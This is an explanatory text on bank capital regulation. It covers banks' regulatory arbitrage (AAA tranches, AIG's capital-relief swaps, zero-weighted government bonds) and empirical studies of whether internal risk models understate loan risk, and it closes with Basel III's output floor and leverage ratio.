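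### Was it arbitrage?

Erel and colleagues estimated that most US bank holding companies held almost none of these securities from 2002 to 2008, with a median below 0.2% of assets. If low capital requirements were the main reason banks bought them, most banks should have bought a lot. Banks with large trading businesses held about 5% on their balance sheets in 2006, and Citigroup held 10.7%, or roughly $201 billion, including its off-balance-sheet vehicles.

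The researchers tested several explanations for these differences. One was that banks that were too big to fail expected the government to bear the worst losses, but among large banks, holdings did not increase with size. Another was that badly designed pay led executives to gamble, but banks with large holdings did not give their top executives worse incentives. (No data existed on the pay of traders below them.) Holdings were also unrelated to an index of how central and independent a bank's risk managers were. This result is consistent with what happened at UBS, where the risk controllers had plenty of information but made the same mistake about AAA ratings as the traders.

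Banks that created securitisations themselves did hold more, and their holdings grew with that business. They may have kept tranches to show buyers that they trusted the product, because they understood it better than other banks did, or because they had not yet sold them. Capital rules could still matter, because a bank could reassure investors with far less capital by keeping a AAA tranche than by keeping the bottom one. Under the US rules, $1 of the bottom tranche could require a full $1 of capital, against 1.6 cents for $1 of a AAA tranche.

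The study rules out simple arbitrage, in which every bank that found capital costly bought as many AAA tranches as it could. The capital rules may still have mattered most to the banks active in securitisation, since those banks may have gained most from saving capital. The 2011 version of the paper, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?*, favoured banks' wish to convince investors over arbitrage as the explanation. The later version is more cautious and says that a "more sophisticated view of regulatory arbitrage" would also fit the findings. Investment banks are missing from the data because they did not report their holdings consistently.

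Before the crisis, banks with large holdings did not look riskier than others on conventional measures such as leverage, once the researchers controlled for other differences between them. During the crisis, the shares of the fifth of banks with the largest holdings returned about 14% less.

### AIG's swaps for European banks

A bank can also lower the risk weight of assets it already holds by paying another firm to guarantee them. In a credit default swap, the seller takes a regular fee and promises to pay if specified loans go bad. American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, sold such swaps to European banks through Banque AIG, a subsidiary in its Financial Products division.

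*Regulatory Capital Transactions*, an internal AIG memo (Habayeb, 2008), explains why banks bought guarantees from Banque AIG. Basel I required capital against a whole pool of loans without allowing for how much safer the top layer was than the rest. But claims on a bank in an OECD country had a risk weight of only 20%. If Banque AIG guaranteed the top layer, the buyer could apply that weight to the guaranteed part instead of the weight for its own borrowers.

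On average, the swaps on corporate loans paid out only after a pool had lost 24.7% of its value. For a bank with $1 billion of such loans, Basel I's weights would have worked as follows:

| | Amount | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the loans, without a swap | $1,000 million | 100% | $80 million |
| Part that the bank still bears | $247 million | 100% | $20 million |
| Part that Banque AIG guarantees | $753 million | 20% | $12 million |
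| Total with the swap | $1,000 million | | $32 million |

The requirement falls by 60%, but the bank still bears every loss it could reasonably expect. The historical loss rate on these loans was 0.01%, or $100,000 on $1 billion. Basel I arguably required too much capital against the top layer, which Basel II later treated as safer, but the bank did not move any of the saved capital to the lower layers, where losses would fall first.

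At the end of 2007, AIG had $379 billion of these swaps outstanding, $230 billion on corporate loans and $149 billion on home loans. Lowering the risk weights to 20%, from 100% for the corporate loans and 50% for the home loans, would have saved the buyers roughly $18 billion of capital.

Habayeb argues that the buyers wanted only the lower requirement. AIG had an interest in this argument, because the memo supported its valuation of the swaps and its expectation that the buyers would cancel them early. But the evidence for it is good. Buyers cancelled $54 billion of swaps in the first two months of 2008, even though a rise in the market price of credit protection had made the swaps more valuable as insurance. They cancelled because Basel II was replacing Basel I, and their own approved models would soon give them a similar reduction without a fee. The French bank BNP Paribas told AIG that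 its model was already approved but that it still needed its swaps during the transition, when the old rules still limited how far its requirement could fall.

The fees also depended little on the risk of the loans. Banque AIG negotiated them according to how badly each bank needed capital relief, and they rose sharply in late 2007. That December, the German lender Hypo Real Estate, which needed a government rescue less than a year later, agreed to pay 0.3% a year.

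The Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's American supervisor, called the risk in the company's super-senior swaps low in its *Targeted Review of AIG* (2007). Yet the total, including swaps that AIG had sold for other purposes, had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in a year. The supervisor's judgement was reasonable for the European loans, which performed well, and the memo reports no serious deterioration in any of the pools.

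AIG got into trouble over a different set of swaps, on CDOs with exposure to US mortgages. As those CDOs lost value, the swap buyers demanded cash as security, and AIG reported that their demands had reached $16.1 billion by the end of July 2008. It was also short of cash in its securities lending business. The US government rescued the company that September and eventually committed up to $182 billion, according to *AIG Statement Summary* (2010).

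The European banks depended on AIG even though they were unlikely ever to claim on their swaps. If AIG had failed, the guaranteed loans would have lost their 20% weight and gone back to a higher one, and the banks would have had to find billions of dollars of capital in the worst month of the crisis. The rule gave a guarantee the same weight however many other banks relied on the same seller, and it took no account of the seller's losses on unrelated business. In March 2009, AIG still had $192.6 billion of the swaps outstanding.

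### Government bonds with a weight of zero

A zero risk weight is the most attractive, since a bank can hold any amount of the asset without more capital. European Union law gave that weight to bonds that any member state's government issued in its own currency. In 2010 a bank therefore needed no capital for Greek or German bonds, though Greek bonds paid far more interest.

Acharya and Steffen (2014), in *The “Greatest” Carry Trade Ever?*, studied how publicly listed banks in the EU's stress tests used this freedom between 2007 and 2013. The tests disclosed each bank's government bonds on five dates from March 2010 to June 2012. Between March and December 2010, banks bought more Spanish and Italian bonds even as the yields on them rose further above Germany's. Banks outside the troubled countries did so too, and they paid for some of the purchases by selling German and French bonds, so their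 exposure evidently did not come only from old positions.

Five snapshots provide little data, so the researchers also measured how each bank's share price moved with bond prices. Bank shares tended to move in the same direction as Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish bonds, and in the opposite direction from German bonds. This is the pattern one would expect from a bank that borrows cheaply for short periods and buys high-yielding bonds. It was stronger at large banks and at banks with a low Tier 1 ratio, which compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its RWA. A bank with a low ratio can replace loans with zero-weighted bonds and raise both its income and its ratio without issuing shares.

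Thinly capitalised banks have more volatile shares whatever they hold, so a strong share-price reaction to bond prices does not prove that a bank held more bonds. The researchers compared the reactions with disclosed figures and found that they were related to banks' government bond holdings, not to their lending to companies and households in the same countries. According to a review by Funcas (2025), a Spanish research foundation, later studies confirmed that weaker banks were the most likely to use central bank money to buy government debt.

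Banks had other reasons to buy these bonds. Governments in trouble may have pressed their own banks to lend to them, and banks in the five countries that had received bailouts held more of the bonds. A weak Italian bank might also have reasoned that it would fail anyway if Italy defaulted, so it had little to lose from holding more Italian debt. Neither reason explains why banks in EU countries outside the euro area bought the bonds. Acharya and Steffen also found that the arbitrage motive was stronger among banks outside the five countries.

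They also found no such pattern at US banks, which they say did not benefit from zero weights. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because US rules were still largely based on Basel I, which gave a zero weight to all OECD governments, and because US banks had less access to cheap funding in euros.

The regulators had chosen the weight themselves, so no bank's model was at fault. They were also not neutral judges of the risk, because a zero weight makes it easier for governments to borrow.

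### Significant risk transfers

Banks still buy protection on their loans to reduce required capital. In a significant risk transfer, a bank typically keeps the loans and pays outside investors, often private credit funds, to take the first losses. The bank can use the lower capital requirement only after a supervisor is satisfied that enough risk has moved to the investors.

A bank with €1 billion of company loans at a 100% weight needs €80 million of capital. If it pays a fund to cover the first €80 million of losses, the remaining €920 million might need only about €11 million, because Basel III allows a weight as low as 15% on the top layer of a securitisation. This is close to the reverse of AIG's swaps, because the fund takes the most likely losses and the bank keeps the remote ones. The fund also usually pays the €80 million in cash at the start, so the protection does not depend on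 the fund's survival.

The risk can still return to banks. If the fund borrowed half of its €80 million from another bank and has no other assets, its own money covers only the first €40 million of losses and the lender bears the next €40 million. The International Monetary Fund warned in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that such lending leaves substantial risk in the banking system with less capital behind it. Protection can also expire before the loans mature, and a bank that relies on it may then have to replace it in a recession, when investors want much higher fees.

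## Tests of whether banks' models understate loan risk

A bank's average risk weight may be low because its loans are safe, or because its model measures risk more finely than the old rules did and gives a lower estimate. Regulators wanted safer loans and better measurement, so a fall in risk weights for either reason is a success. The average may also be low because the model contains an honest mistake, or because the bank chose the model or its data to produce a low figure. Better modelling can correct a mistake, but preventing deliberate understatement requires different incentives.

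Researchers cannot observe a bank's motives, so they look for patterns that only one explanation predicts. Comparing estimates with later defaults shows whether the estimates were too low. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower rules out differences between their loans as the reason the estimates differ. If estimates are lowest where a low figure saves the bank most, honest error is a less likely explanation.

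### German company loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses unusually good data for all three comparisons. Germany's central bank keeps a register of loans of €1.5 million or more, and from 2008 banks also had to report each borrower's probability of default (PD) and whether the loan was under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use IRB. These were mostly the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans.

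These banks each gave the supervisor a plan for moving their loans to IRB one portfolio at a time, over up to five years. The supervisor had to approve the model for each portfolio, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. When a portfolio moved, all its loans moved permanently. So for several years, the same bank had some company loans whose capital requirement depended on its own PDs and others still on the standardised approach, where PDs did not affect the requirement. It estimated PDs for both groups because it needed them to get the remaining models approved.

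The table gives averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Loans still on the standardised approach | Loans on IRB |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight under the IRB formula | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The estimated PD was about a third below the actual default rate on IRB loans and about a fifth above it on loans still waiting for IRB approval. Germany's recession in 2008 and 2009 does not fully explain the low IRB estimates. A PD is supposed to be a long-run average, so defaults should exceed it in a recession, but the same recession hit the loans waiting for approval, and the IRB estimates were still too low in 2012, well into the recovery.

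The two groups might have contained different kinds of company, so the researchers looked at companies that borrowed from two or more of the 45 banks, with one loan in a portfolio already on IRB and another in a portfolio not yet moved to it. A German company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them, so the banks were estimating the chance of the same event. The PD on the IRB loan was 22–29% lower than on the other loan. For a typical loan, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

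Some of this gap may arise because banks were cautious in estimating PDs for loans whose models were awaiting approval. Those estimates were too high on average, and a bank that wants a model approved has a reason to make it look careful. But this caution cannot explain why PDs on IRB loans were below the actual default rate.

Interest rates suggest that the banks did not trust their own PDs. The same company paid more on its IRB loan than on its other loan, although the IRB loan had the lower PD. If the bank had trusted that PD, competition should have pushed the rate down. Basel II's use test was meant to prevent this by making banks use the same estimates for lending as for setting their capital. The evidence on interest rates is thinner than the rest because the register does not record them. The researchers worked them out from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for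 only 11,759 of about 297,000 yearly observations.

### Where the German estimates were lowest

Under the IRB formula, required capital rises steeply with the PD at first and then more slowly, so cutting a PD from 0.2% to 0.1% saves much more capital than cutting it from 5.2% to 5.1%. Behn and colleagues divided the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD and calculated how much capital the unsecured part of each loan would have needed if the bank had used the actual default rate.

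| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100, reported PD | Capital per €100, actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all four groups, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. The loans with the lowest PDs account for €24.4 billion of that.

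This figure probably overstates the bias. PD estimates contain random errors, so sorting loans by estimated PD puts those with accidentally low estimates into the bottom group. That group's default rate would then exceed the estimate even if the model were right on average. But random errors should also put loans with accidentally high estimates into the top group, making its default rate lower than estimated. The top group's default rate was instead a fifth higher than estimated, so chance cannot be the whole explanation. The same-firm comparison avoids this problem and gives a much smaller effect.

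Thinly capitalised banks gain more from reporting a low probability of default (PD) because they are closer to the minimum capital requirement. Among internal ratings-based (IRB) loans to the same company in the same year, these banks reported lower PDs. At banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, the pattern reversed and PDs were higher than actual default rates. Banks that depended more on interest income, and so had more at stake in the rules for loans, also reported lower PDs. Larger IRB banks reported somewhat higher PDs for the same company.

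The researchers found that the understatement of risk was concentrated in new lending. They found no cuts to PDs on existing loans when a portfolio moved to IRB, which a supervisor could easily have spotted. The gap between defaults and PDs was larger for IRB loans made in the year after the rules took effect in 2007 than for those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans on the standardised approach showed no such change. Loan officers may have stopped passing on bad news that does not appear in a company's accounts, such as doubts about its managers. The approved model would then stay the same while the information going into it got worse.

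The models for IRB loans were slightly better in one respect than the models for loans still on the standardised approach, which was distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of every one, so the evidence of good ranking that banks often have does not show whether the capital requirement is right.

### Innocent explanations for the German results

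Suppose several banks estimate a company's PD, each with some error. The bank with the lowest estimate will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan, and only its estimate goes into the register. PDs on new loans would then be too low even though no bank had tried to understate them. This winner's curse fits the finding that new loans had the worst estimates. It fits less well with the interest rates, because a bank that won a loan because its estimate was too optimistic should have charged less.

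The models might have understated risk because the rules were too rigid. A bank had to stick to its approved model, and a loan officer who overrode the model's results too often would attract the supervisor's attention. Loan officers had more freedom over interest rates, which might be why rates predicted defaults better than PDs did. If rigidity were the problem, banks with more discretion should have estimated risk more accurately. But Behn and colleagues found that loans on advanced IRB, where the bank also estimates LGD, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans on foundation IRB. They could not confirm this comparison with the stricter statistical controls they used elsewhere.

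Supervisors delayed IRB approval for portfolios with too little data, so the IRB portfolios had the longest histories. This weakens the more general defence that PDs were low because data histories were short, since a lack of data should have made the estimates for the other portfolios worse.

The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they leave open whether the new rules did more harm than good. Banks on IRB increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, which may have helped borrowers. The researchers say competent supervisors could have missed the problem because a large bank may have more than 100 models, supervisors assessed them one at a time, and nobody sent them the interest rates. The pattern became visible only when the researchers combined all the banks' loans.

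### Risk weights in 21 countries

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, looked for a similar pattern between 2004 and 2010 in 115 banks from 21 OECD countries, all of which received approval for IRB at some point. The ratio of RWA to total assets averaged 51.5% and fell by 2.9 percentage points when a bank received approval. If capital stayed the same, this drop would raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2%.

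Regulators had intended some reduction, so the fall proves little by itself. The researchers tried to find out what caused it.

If the fall was due to banks moving into safer assets, it should disappear once the comparison allows for the types of asset they held. Few banks published enough detail for this test, which left only 148 observations. In this sample the average fall was no longer statistically significant, but banks with little capital still showed a fall.

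If the models simply measured risk better, average risk weights should have risen before banks failed. Among banks that failed or needed rescue between 2007 and 2010, the average risk weight rose beforehand at those that had not adopted IRB, but not at those that had. At the thinly capitalised IRB banks in this group, it fell. This is the study's most worrying result, because the measure meant to show these banks' risk made them look safer as they approached failure.

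Mariathasan and Merrouche concluded that banks' strategic modelling caused part of the fall in risk weights. If the models had contained honest mistakes, banks using them should have made more bad loans, and the quality of supervision should have made little difference. But weak banks did not report more bad loans after their models were approved. Risk weights also fell less in countries with stronger external audits, and more in countries where one supervisor had many IRB banks to watch.

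The last step is less secure than the others. The researchers acknowledge that weak banks may have been slow to admit that loans had gone bad. They also think a supervisor is unlikely to find honest errors that the bank has missed, but the formula error in JPMorgan's trading model shows that a careful outsider could sometimes do so. They measured weakness by capital relative to total assets. A bank with many mortgages can look weak on that measure, and mortgages got some of the largest reductions under IRB. Balance sheets alone cannot rule out that mortgages explain the result, so studies of individual loans are stronger evidence.

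### Banks that shared a loan

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one company on the same terms. US regulators collect the participating banks' risk estimates, so researchers can compare different banks' estimates for the same loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used data on 15 large banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) was from the median estimate of the banks reporting on it.

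Some banks reported consistently lower probabilities of default (PDs) than others. On average, one bank's PDs were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs, by an average of 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in their Tier 1 ratio. The typical loan had a PD of 0.7%. When loans were weighted by size, the gap in PDs between weakly and strongly capitalized banks could reach one percentage point. A smaller change, from a PD of 1.5% to 0.8%, would cut the risk weight on an average loan in the sample from about 90% to 75%.

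The researchers compared each bank with itself over time and found that its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were lower when its capital ratio was lower. They made this comparison because a bank that likes risk might hold little capital and also be optimistic about its borrowers. The relationship held when they controlled for how selective each bank was, since a weak bank might join only loans it considers unusually safe. It was larger among banks that had just arranged the loan and so had less choice about taking part.

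The effect was also stronger for private companies, where less information is public and banks have more room for judgement. Weak banks' PDs explained less of the variation in interest rates on the loans those banks arranged. This suggests, as in Germany, that the banks knew things about borrowers that their PDs did not reflect.

Differences in understatement between risky and safe borrowers are not strong support for the theory that banks lower PDs to save capital, because the theory can explain either pattern. Plosser and Santos found that weak capital lowered PDs most for risky borrowers. They attributed this to the shape of the IRB formula, which requires a bank to cut a high PD by more to save the same amount of capital. Behn and colleagues used the same shape to predict the most understatement for safe borrowers, where a small cut saves the most capital, and their results matched the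 prediction. The two findings need not conflict, because Plosser and Santos measured the effect of weak capital in US data in percentage points, while Behn and colleagues' same-firm comparison in Germany used percentages.

The US comparison shows which banks estimated less risk than others on the same loan, but not whether the low or the high estimates were closer to actual defaults.

### The study that found little bias in PDs

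Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found more reassuring results for probabilities of default (PDs). They used a May 2011 Federal Reserve survey of nine large US banks, covering 659 loans that at least two of the banks shared. Two banks' PDs for the same loan often differed a lot. In half of the pairs, the gap was more than 0.17 percentage points, compared with a median PD of 0.36%. But only three banks' PDs were clearly and consistently above or below the median bank's, and bank identity explained only a small part of the variation.

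Banks' estimates of loss given default (LGD) differed widely. On average, one bank's were 12.8 percentage points below the median bank's, and another's were 17.4 points above. Required capital is proportional to LGD, so with a typical LGD of about 41%, the bank with the higher estimates would need roughly twice as much capital as the other for the same loans.

The researchers argue that much of this could be legitimate. Banks differ in how well they recover money from a failed borrower, so a loan's true LGD depends partly on who holds it. Banks also took smaller shares of loans to which they gave high LGDs, which suggests they believed their own figures. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues likewise found in *Banking on Disagreement* that borrowers paid higher interest when lenders disagreed about their PD, including when lenders disagreed because their models or private information differed. This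 would make sense if some of the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the borrower.

Even when no bank has a stake in the answer, risk models can differ by as much as the German study's main estimate. *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013) cites a comparison of academic models on a sample of bonds rated BBB. The most pessimistic model gave a capital requirement of 2.8% and the most optimistic gave 2.3%, which is 18% less. A supervisor therefore cannot object that one bank's choice of the 2.3% model is unscientific, but if banks choose it more often when they are short of capital, scientific judgement is not the only reason for their choice.

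In 2011 the nine banks were all in or approaching a trial period, and their official capital requirements still came from Basel I. The study therefore shows how far their estimates differed when a low PD did not immediately reduce the capital they had to hold. The US banks in Plosser and Santos' sample were in a similar position, although Plosser and Santos argue that a bank expecting to use a model would already prefer a favourable one. In one of their tests, the link between weak capital and low PDs was statistically significant only for foreign banks, some of which may already have been using their estimates for official capital ratios at home.

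### Supervisors compare the models

Bank supervisors can ask banks to rate the same hypothetical portfolio, so that differences between their real loan books don't affect the comparison. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) did this with 32 large international banks, as part of a wider study of more than 100 banks. The 32 banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The committee then calculated how far each bank's estimates would move its capital ratio from a 10% benchmark.

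Arnal and Lannoo report that the ratio stayed between 9% and 11% for 22 of the 32 banks. The ratios of the other ten moved by up to two percentage points in either direction. With the same capital, a bank reporting a 12% ratio has a third less RWA than one reporting 8%. Both defenders and critics of internal models can cite these results, but the exercise cannot show which estimates were right because a hypothetical portfolio has no defaults.

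The Basel Committee attributed much of the variation in banks' actual risk weights to real differences in their assets, and the rest to differences in the practices of both banks and supervisors. The supervisors' part weakens the case against the banks, because two equally honest banks will report different figures if one country's supervisor demands a larger safety margin in estimated default probabilities than another's. A later committee study found that average risk weights on mortgage portfolios ranged from 5% to 80%. These were real portfolios, which could differ in risk, so the range alone doesn't show how much of the variation came from modelling. Mariathasan and Merrouche report that the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, also found in 2013 that both real risk and other factors drove differences in risk weights.

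The European Central Bank (ECB) examined the models themselves in its Targeted Review of Internal Models between 2016 and 2021. The review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised banks' risk-weighted assets (RWA) by about €275 billion, an increase of about 12% for the models reviewed. This lowered banks' main capital ratio by about 0.7 percentage points. At a minimum ratio of 8%, the extra RWA requires about €22 billion of capital.

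Banks were already using these models with a supervisor's approval. If the original approvals had let through only random errors, the corrections should have roughly cancelled out, so a large net increase suggests that the approved estimates leaned towards low risk. But part of the increase has other causes. A supervisor looks harder for estimates that are too low than for ones that are too high, and may add a safety margin where data are weak. Standards had also become stricter since many of the approvals. The count of 5,000 findings is weaker evidence than the €275 billion increase, because a finding can mean anything from missing documents to a serious error.

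The ECB's result is another reason to think that the German total, unlike the same-firm result, is too high. The €34.7 billion shortfall that Behn and colleagues calculated for company loans at 45 German banks is larger than the €22 billion that the ECB's review added for banks across the euro area. The difference could also arise because the models improved after 2012 or because the ECB corrected only what it could prove.

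Approval gained meaning over time because the supervisor could re-examine approved models and correct them. The review ended only in 2021, 14 years after banks began using IRB. Arnal and Lannoo add that material differences between banks remained even after the review.

### The hidden choice of model

If banks' models are too optimistic by mistake, a regulator can raise every bank's capital requirement to allow for the error. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) shows why this can backfire when banks choose their models strategically. In what Colliard calls a "hidden model" problem, only the bank knows which model is right, and it reports whichever one is most profitable.

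In Colliard's theory, a bank has a fixed amount of capital, so its capital requirement limits how much it can lend. An optimistic risk model lowers the requirement and lets the bank lend more. When regulators tighten the rules, banks lend less and the interest rate on loans rises. Each extra loan is then more profitable, so banks gain more from using an optimistic model. The table gives an invented example of a bank with $8 of capital.

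| | Before tightening | After tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement with the correct model | 8% | 10% |
| Requirement with an optimistic model | 6% | 7.5% |
| Lending with the correct model | $100 | $80 |
| Lending with the optimistic model | $133 | $107 |
| Profit on each extra dollar lent | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Gain from the optimistic model | $0.33 | $0.53 |

Suppose that using the optimistic model costs the bank $0.50, in consultants' fees and the risk of trouble with the supervisor. The bank, honest until then, switches to that model when the rule is tightened. Colliard shows that enough banks may switch for the tighter rule to make bank failures more likely.

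The result depends on how much loan rates rise. In the example, the optimistic model allows $27 of extra lending after the change, down from $33, so the profit on each dollar has to rise by more than a quarter before the temptation to use that model grows. Banks may not be able to raise their rates that much if companies can easily borrow from bond investors instead.

A leverage ratio can also encourage banks that it does not directly constrain to understate their risk. It mainly limits lending by safe banks, whose risk-based requirements are low. When safe banks lend less, loan rates rise, and riskier banks gain more from understating their risk and taking over the lending. Colliard applies the same argument to floors under model results. He would instead make capital requirements less sensitive to what each bank reports. If a low-risk report cuts the requirement from 7% to 5% rather than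 from 8% to 4%, the reward for a false report is half as large. However, banks with truly safe loans then have to hold more capital than they need.

The theory also suggests a way to tell strategy from error. An increase in loan demand or a tighter capital rule should make strategic banks adopt more optimistic models, but should not affect banks that have made an honest mistake. The German, OECD and US studies tested the related question of whether weak banks report less risk, but none tested this prediction directly.

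### Penalties and audits

A regulator could in principle solve the problem by fining a bank when its losses far exceed the likely range predicted by its model, which would give the bank a reason to report the right model. The multiplier on trading models works roughly like this, but Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, concludes from banks' model revisions that the actual penalties are too weak to deter under-reporting.

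Penalties are much harder to use for loans, because the IRB formula aims to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. Colliard points out that if a bank reported a risk ten times too low, a regulator would wait a hundred years on average for excess losses to appear.

When the loss came, the bank might be unable to pay the fine, which was also the weakness of the precommitment proposal. Suppose two models give the same predictions for ordinary years, but one puts the chance of an 8% loss at 0.1% and the other at 2%. A bank that reports the optimistic model may need only 4% capital. An 8% loss would be strong evidence that it chose the wrong model, but would also wipe out the bank. A bank that reported the cautious model and held 10% capital would survive the loss and could pay a fine, but would not deserve one.

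Colliard considers three ways around this. The regulator could set capital requirements so high that every bank would survive to face its penalty. It could reward banks that report high risk. Or it could promise to rescue banks that had reported cautiously and let the optimistic ones fail. The third option works best in theory, but the rescues of IKB, Sachsen LB and Northern Rock make it hard to believe a government would keep that promise.

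In the published version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, the supervisor can audit models before losses occur to discourage banks from choosing biased ones. Because audits are expensive, it is worth making capital requirements less sensitive to the models so that less auditing is needed. The paper also explains why a national supervisor might deliberately avoid close scrutiny. A supervisor who thinks an international capital rule is too strict cannot change it, but can tolerate models that produce lower requirements. Behn and colleagues doubt that German supervisors were deliberately lenient, because central bankers' later speeches treated the understatement of risk as surprising and unwelcome.

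## Basel III's output floor and the move away from internal models

Supervisors need years to review banks' models one at a time, and the ECB's review still left material differences between banks. In December 2017 the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee agreed on a limit that applies even when nobody has found a fault in a bank's model. Under this output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (RWA) cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount calculated using the standardised approaches. Banks must also publish their standardised RWA, according to the Bank for International Settlements' announcement *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*. Outsiders can then see how much of a bank's capital ratio comes from its models.

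### How the floor works

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* contains the rule:

RWA = the larger of modelled RWA and 72.5% × standardised RWA.

Modelled RWA here means a bank's total under all the methods it normally uses, including standardised methods for the risks it does not model. The table shows the committee's own example, with the figures read as billions of dollars. The last column, which is not in the committee's example, shows what would happen if the floor applied to each line separately.

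| | Bank's own methods | Standardised | Floor applied line by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, class A | 45 | 80 | 58 |
| Loans, class B | 5 | 32 | 23.2 |
| Loans, class C (not modelled) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Operational risk (not modelled) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 140 | 108.1 |

The floor is 72.5% of $140 billion, or $101.5 billion. That is more than the bank's own total of $76 billion, so the bank must use the floor. At a minimum ratio of 8%, its required capital rises by about a third, from $6.08 billion to $8.12 billion. This is still less than the $11.2 billion that the standardised approaches alone would require.

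Because the floor applies to the total, savings on one kind of risk can use up the room for savings on another. This bank may go $38.5 billion below the standardised total. Its model for class A saves $35 billion, leaving only $3.5 billion for everything else, so most of the $27 billion saving on class B has no effect. But risks that a bank does not model can leave room for a very low estimate elsewhere. The bank counts class C and operational risk in full, while the floor counts only 72.5% of them. That creates $6.6 billion of extra room, which is why the line-by-line total is higher than $101.5 billion.

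Once the floor applies, a bank saves no more capital by reporting even less risk. The bank in the example could correct its figure for class B from $5 billion to $30 billion without needing any more capital. But a bank whose modelled total is above its floor still saves capital by lowering its estimates, until it reaches the floor. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* describes the floor's effect as a cap of 27.5% on the capital that models can save.

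### Earlier floors

Basel II's floors were temporary and based on the crude Basel I weights that the new models were supposed to replace, so banks had to keep calculating the Basel I requirement to know whether the new one was high enough. The 2017 floor is permanent and based on the standardised approaches, which the committee rewrote at the same time to make them more sensitive to risk.

The United States already had a stricter floor. The Collins Amendment, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, made the capital rules for ordinary banks a minimum for the largest ones as well. The largest US banks therefore calculate their capital ratios twice, once with their models and once with the standardised approach, and must satisfy both. This is in effect a floor of 100%, because using a model can raise a bank's requirement above the standardised figure but cannot reduce it below that figure. In the Basel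 example, such a rule would require $11.2 billion of capital.

### Limits on what banks may estimate

Basel III limits the estimates that go into the final figure as well as the figure itself. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets a minimum probability of default of 0.05% for loans to companies and banks. For company loans under advanced IRB, it also sets a minimum loss given default (LGD): 25% if the loan is unsecured, 10% if it is fully secured by property or customer invoices, and 15% if it is fully secured by other physical collateral such as machinery. Loans fully secured by cash or similar financial assets have no minimum LGD.

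If collateral covers only part of a loan, the minimum LGD is a weighted average of the minimums for the secured and unsecured parts. Suppose a company borrows $100 against a building worth $100. The rules discount the building by 40%, so $60 of the loan counts as secured. The minimum LGD is then 60% × 10% + 40% × 25%, or 16%. Required capital is proportional to LGD, so if the bank had estimated 8% for this loan, its requirement would double.

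The minimum probability of default (PD) does much less to correct underestimates. If a bank reports a PD of 0.05% for companies whose true PD is 0.45%, an error about as large as the one for the safest-looking German companies, the rule changes nothing because the estimate is already at the minimum. A minimum high enough to correct such errors would also remove most of the distinction between very safe companies and fairly safe ones.

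According to Arnal and Lannoo, the committee no longer lets banks use IRB for shares they own, or advanced IRB for loans to banks, other financial institutions and companies with annual revenue above €500 million. Banks can still use foundation IRB for these loans, with the regulator's LGD for an unsecured loan to a large non-financial company now set at 40%. For operational risk, banks must now use a standardised formula instead of their own models.

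Large companies rarely default, so a bank has few cases from which to estimate how much it would lose if one did. Restricting banks' own estimates of loss given default (LGD) also fits Firestone and Rezende's finding that banks disagreed more consistently about LGDs than about probabilities of default (PDs). The restriction does not address the low estimates in Germany, because those were PDs, which banks may still supply.

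### The leverage ratio

The output floor relies on the standardised weights, which can also be wrong. If an asset's standardised weight is zero, 72.5% of it is also zero. Basel III therefore adds a leverage ratio, which requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, whatever the risk weights are. The risk-based rule requires Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of RWA. The table shows the minimum Tier 1 capital for four banks that each hold $100 of a single asset, excluding the buffers that apply on top.

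| Asset | Weight the bank uses | Risk-based rule | With output floor | Leverage ratio | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | $0 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| Very safe mortgages | 20% | $1.20 | $1.20 | $3 | $3 |
| Company loans, standardised weight | 100% | $6 | $6 | $3 | $6 |
| The same loans, with a low model estimate | 20% | $1.20 | $4.35 | $3 | $4.35 |

In the last row, a bank's model has cut the risk weight on ordinary company loans from 100% to 20%. Without other limits, the bank would need only $1.20 of capital. The leverage ratio raises that to $3, and the output floor raises it to $4.35. The leverage ratio protects less here, but it doesn't require anyone to judge how risky the loans are. It would also have limited purchases of Greek bonds in 2010, whereas the zero risk weight did not.

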